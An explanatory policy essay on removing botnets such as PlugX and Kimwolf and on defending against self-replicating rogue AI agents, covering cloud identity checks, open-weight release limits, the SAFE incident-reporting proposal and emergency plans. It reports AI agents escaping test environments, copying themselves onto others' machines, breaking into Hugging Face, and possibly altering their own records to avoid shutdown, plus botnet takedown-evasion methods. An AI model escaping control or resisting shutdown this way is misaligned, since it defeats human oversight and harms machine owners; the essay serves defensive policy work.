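The PlugX malware shows how a removal works. Infected computers contact a command server for instructions. In 2023 researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, gained control of one of these servers. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that taking over its IP address cost $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted the server each day, and in six months the researchers counted 2.5 million in more than 170 countries.

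Sekoia also found that the server could send a command that made PlugX delete itself. The company could have cleaned up thousands of computers this way, but according to The Record its researchers worried about possible legal problems. They brought in the French authorities, who worked with the FBI. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did nothing else to the computers, then obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI told the owners afterwards through their internet providers.

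Schneier (2025), in *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, notes that at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses over time, so these figures don't give a success rate.

Thirty-four countries asked Sekoia for records of networks infected with the PlugX malware and 22 expressed interest in removing it, but only ten went ahead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Sekoia had made the technical work easy by building a website where officials could select the networks they wanted to clean, but the legal work was still difficult. In a similar campaign against self-copying agents, copies left in the other 24 countries could reinfect any machine in the ten that was still vulnerable.

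Botnets whose operators fight back are harder to deal with. By January 2026 Kimwolf had taken over more than two million Android TV devices, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* reports that Black Lotus Labs, part of the network operator Lumen, began discarding traffic to Kimwolf's command servers in October 2025. In December unknown parties took down its command domains at least three times, according to The Hacker News (2025). The operators responded by listing their server's address in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on a blockchain.

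The largest action came in March 2026, when US investigators, with court approval, seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets. Together, the four had infected more than three million devices. Police in Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran the botnets on the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). A Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf was under arrest by the end of May.

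CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* dates a new version of Kimwolf to February, a month before the seizures. It adds that this version's blockchain listing leaves investigators with no company to serve an order on and no domain record to seize. If the listing fails, the malware switches to Tor, a network that hides where a server is. Unit 42, the research group that analysed this version, found that the developers had added the fallback in direct response to the December takedowns.

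Botnet operators don't always defeat takedowns. The operators of an earlier botnet of more than 200,000 devices tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. Even a temporary disruption protects people from attacks while it lasts. But Kimwolf's developers needed only a couple of months to work around a takedown, and an AI agent that can rewrite its own code might need less.

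Internet providers very effectively fought Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. They told customers that a device was infected and limited those customers to a short list of safe websites until they fixed the device. Anthropic recommends the same approach for AI worms, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*.

### Copies without a command server

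Most of these successes depended on a command server. An agent with its own weights and instructions doesn't need orders from a server, so there may be none to seize. Clark quotes the Toronto researchers making this point about their worm.

| Method | Example | Does it depend on a central server? | Use against copies that run by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a command to self-delete | PlugX | Yes | None, unless the copies accept outside commands |
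| Seize servers and domains | Kimwolf, March 2026 | Yes | Only if the copies share a server |
| Discard traffic to command servers | Kimwolf, from October 2025 | Yes | Only if the copies share a server |
| Restrict an infected customer's connection | Mirai | No | Good, if the provider can recognise the infection |
| Wipe and secure each machine | Ordinary security work | No | Good, but slow |

Real AI botnets may be less independent than this suggests. Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that an AI botnet would probably install a small coordination tool on each device instead of a whole copy of the model. The tool would take instructions from elsewhere in the network, so defenders could look for their source and perhaps seize it. In Anthropic's test, too, switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have left the small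 models on the devices without a coordinator. Defenders would lose this advantage if small models became able to do the whole job without one.

The methods that need no central server must deal with machines one at a time and require the cooperation of people who never had anything to do with the AI system. Several proposals would therefore place duties on those people before an outbreak.

### Duties for cloud companies and device makers

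An AI agent has to go through a company to rent a server. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work websites, because a rogue AI could use them to earn money and spend it on computing power. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator can identify and locate a cloud company and test its checks with false applications, and the company can close an account within minutes.

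Identity checks would not stop every agent that rents machines. Alice's agent used her account, which had already passed any check when she opened it. Cloud companies could also ask customers to confirm unusual purchases, as banks do with card payments. Neither measure would stop an agent that breaks into machines instead of renting them.

Rules for those machines are best aimed at whoever makes or sells them. The United Kingdom bans easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected devices, and Engadget reports that Anthropic cites this law as a model. The standard is definite, and an inspector can check it by buying a device and trying the password. The rule also helps against other malware, so it would be worth having even if AI worms never appeared.

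Kimwolf shows the limits of a password rule. It mostly infected unofficial TV boxes, in some cases through preinstalled apps. It also reached devices behind home firewalls through residential proxy networks, which route other people's traffic through household connections. A strong password would not prevent either kind of infection. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, told CyberScoop that botnets are growing because more people are buying "weird internet-connected stuff". A regulator would have to stop shops and online marketplaces from selling insecure boxes, and would still have to wait years for people to throw out the ones they already own.

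### Limits on releasing open weights

A release rule could require the developer to test whether a model can break into a machine, install itself and spread further, and to withhold the weights if it can.

Safeguards inside an open-weight model are a poor substitute for developer control because they can be removed. The AI evaluation company EquiStamp worked with the non-profit FAR.AI on ways of removing them. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google" works, and that nobody has a robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

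Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as writing in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The company instead wants mandatory safety testing and controls on chip exports to China. Mandatory testing achieves little unless failing the test has consequences, in which case it comes close to a release limit.

A limit would also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the leading commercial models refused to analyse the attack files because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. AI Central reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The same model spread across all the devices in Anthropic's test, so a strict limit on its release would have deprived Hugging Face of a useful tool.

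Commercial developers could reduce this drawback by giving verified investigators access to models that don't refuse. The international problem is harder to fix, since the most capable open-weight models come from China and a limit that only the United States or the EU adopted would not stop their publication. A limit would be most useful for the next generation of small models, if they can do what only larger ones can do now.

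### Shared tracking of rogue agents

In August 2026 more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a system for reporting incidents caused by AI agents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft of the system, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report when an AI system accesses somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses.

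Unlike California's law, SAFE would require reports even when no one had been injured. If an agent copied itself onto another company's server, a member would have to report it as unauthorised access. The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would not have to work out what the agent or its operator intended. A copy that stayed on its operator's own machines might count only as a near miss, or not at all.

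Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, which is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. The confidential report to SAFE would be due within four business days. With a weekend in between, that could be six days, long enough for copies that double every three days to increase fourfold.

SAFE would also require members to preserve evidence, such as prompts, login details and records of what the agent did. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. This fits an agent on its operator's own network, but an escaped copy's harness is on a stranger's machine, where the agent may be able to alter the records. Members should keep a second record somewhere the agent can't reach.

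The system would be voluntary, and the draft gives members no legal protection if they disclose something damaging. After California used OpenAI's disclosures against it in court, lawyers may advise companies to report as little as they can. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been little pushback, but that was three months before California sued. A criminal would never join, but if the criminal's agent entered a member's server, the member could still report it.

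### Emergency plans

If copies spread faster than owners could remove them, governments would have to decide when to treat the problem as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear threshold for this decision. It recommends that developers write procedures for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw warning signs and let the test continue, which supports this recommendation. Governments could declare an emergency once a copy outside its developer's network is confirmed to have made another working copy. This threshold is definite, and it would be reached while there were still few machines to clean.

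An emergency team would also need to know whose agents it was dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue agents, participants played senior US security officials advising the president. Attribution emerged as a key need because it affects how a government should respond to other countries. A government that mistook a runaway agent for a foreign attack could retaliate against a country that was not involved.

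*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident. It considers swarms of moderately capable agents spread across cloud servers and household devices, and its strongest measures include splitting or shutting down networks and denying the agents computing power. Governments would need legal authority to order shutdowns across whole industries and the technical means to carry them out. They would have to prepare both beforehand, because a legislature could not debate such powers in the four days that the growth rates assumed here would allow.

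The most drastic options appear in a 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer, which explores what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI spread around the world:

- detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude, so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics
- shut down the global internet
- release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one

The nuclear option would be absurd against copies that were only using other people's electricity without permission, and it could do more harm than many of the attacks it was meant to stop. An internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading but would not delete them. Copies with their own weights could keep running on disconnected machines and start spreading again when the connection returned. The shutdown would also prevent defenders from sending out security updates.

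A defensive AI seems the most promising of the three because it could work machine by machine without a central server. Clark has a similar idea, in which people release agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. But such agents would have to enter computers without their owners' permission, and Sekoia hesitated to do that even with a single well-tested command. Governments could agree in advance on what a defensive agent may do and where, since otherwise one country's agent would look much like a cyberattack to other countries.

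### Whether ordinary security would be enough

Sceptics think these plans address an unlikely problem. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) summarises their main argument that AI models are too large to move efficiently and that enough computing power to run them independently would be hard to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who expects large transfers to attract attention, told The Guardian that even "a medium level of monitoring" could make the results much less frightening, as quoted by Futurism.

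In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), computer scientist Vishal Misra blames the escapes of 2026 on "extremely lax" security around the test environments. If that is right, better containment would prevent many future escapes. Bailey expects the defence against AI worms to look like existing security work, such as installing updates, isolating devices and choosing good passwords. He thinks AI mainly automates work that botnet developers used to do by hand, which makes attacks easier but not new.

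METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents, which could pay for chips with money from scams and avoid shutdown by spreading across many small, hidden clusters. The argument is about what sufficiently capable agents could do, and no experiment has yet tested the whole sequence. But it does answer the objection about computing power, since an agent with money can rent or buy suitable machines.

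Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Amodei warned in September that AI might hijack the entire internet within six to 12 months.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about speed. At a constant doubling time of three days, one copy would become two million in about nine weeks. Kimwolf took roughly four months to reach that size with people running it, and Anthropic itself expects an AI botnet on cheap devices to grow more slowly than some conventional malware, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Three-day doubling therefore probably would not last long, and defenders who noticed early would have weeks to respond. Anthropic's experiments also did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres, where it could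 run much faster.

The sceptics' argument is weaker when applied to removing the copies. O'Reilly is describing company networks, where it is someone's job to notice a 100-gigabyte transfer. Nobody monitors most household devices, and botnets persist despite decades of standard advice about good security habits. The PlugX malware, which could neither think nor repair itself, still had tens of thousands of infected machines contacting a server that its operators had abandoned.

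Anthropic's researchers seem to expect something similar from AI. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they recommend securing systems against replicators and preparing for a world where replicators are "here to stay". Defenders would then try to keep the number of copies low, much as they do with botnets today. They would need a permanent budget and the authority to clean machines in many countries, and fining the original developer would not provide either for long.
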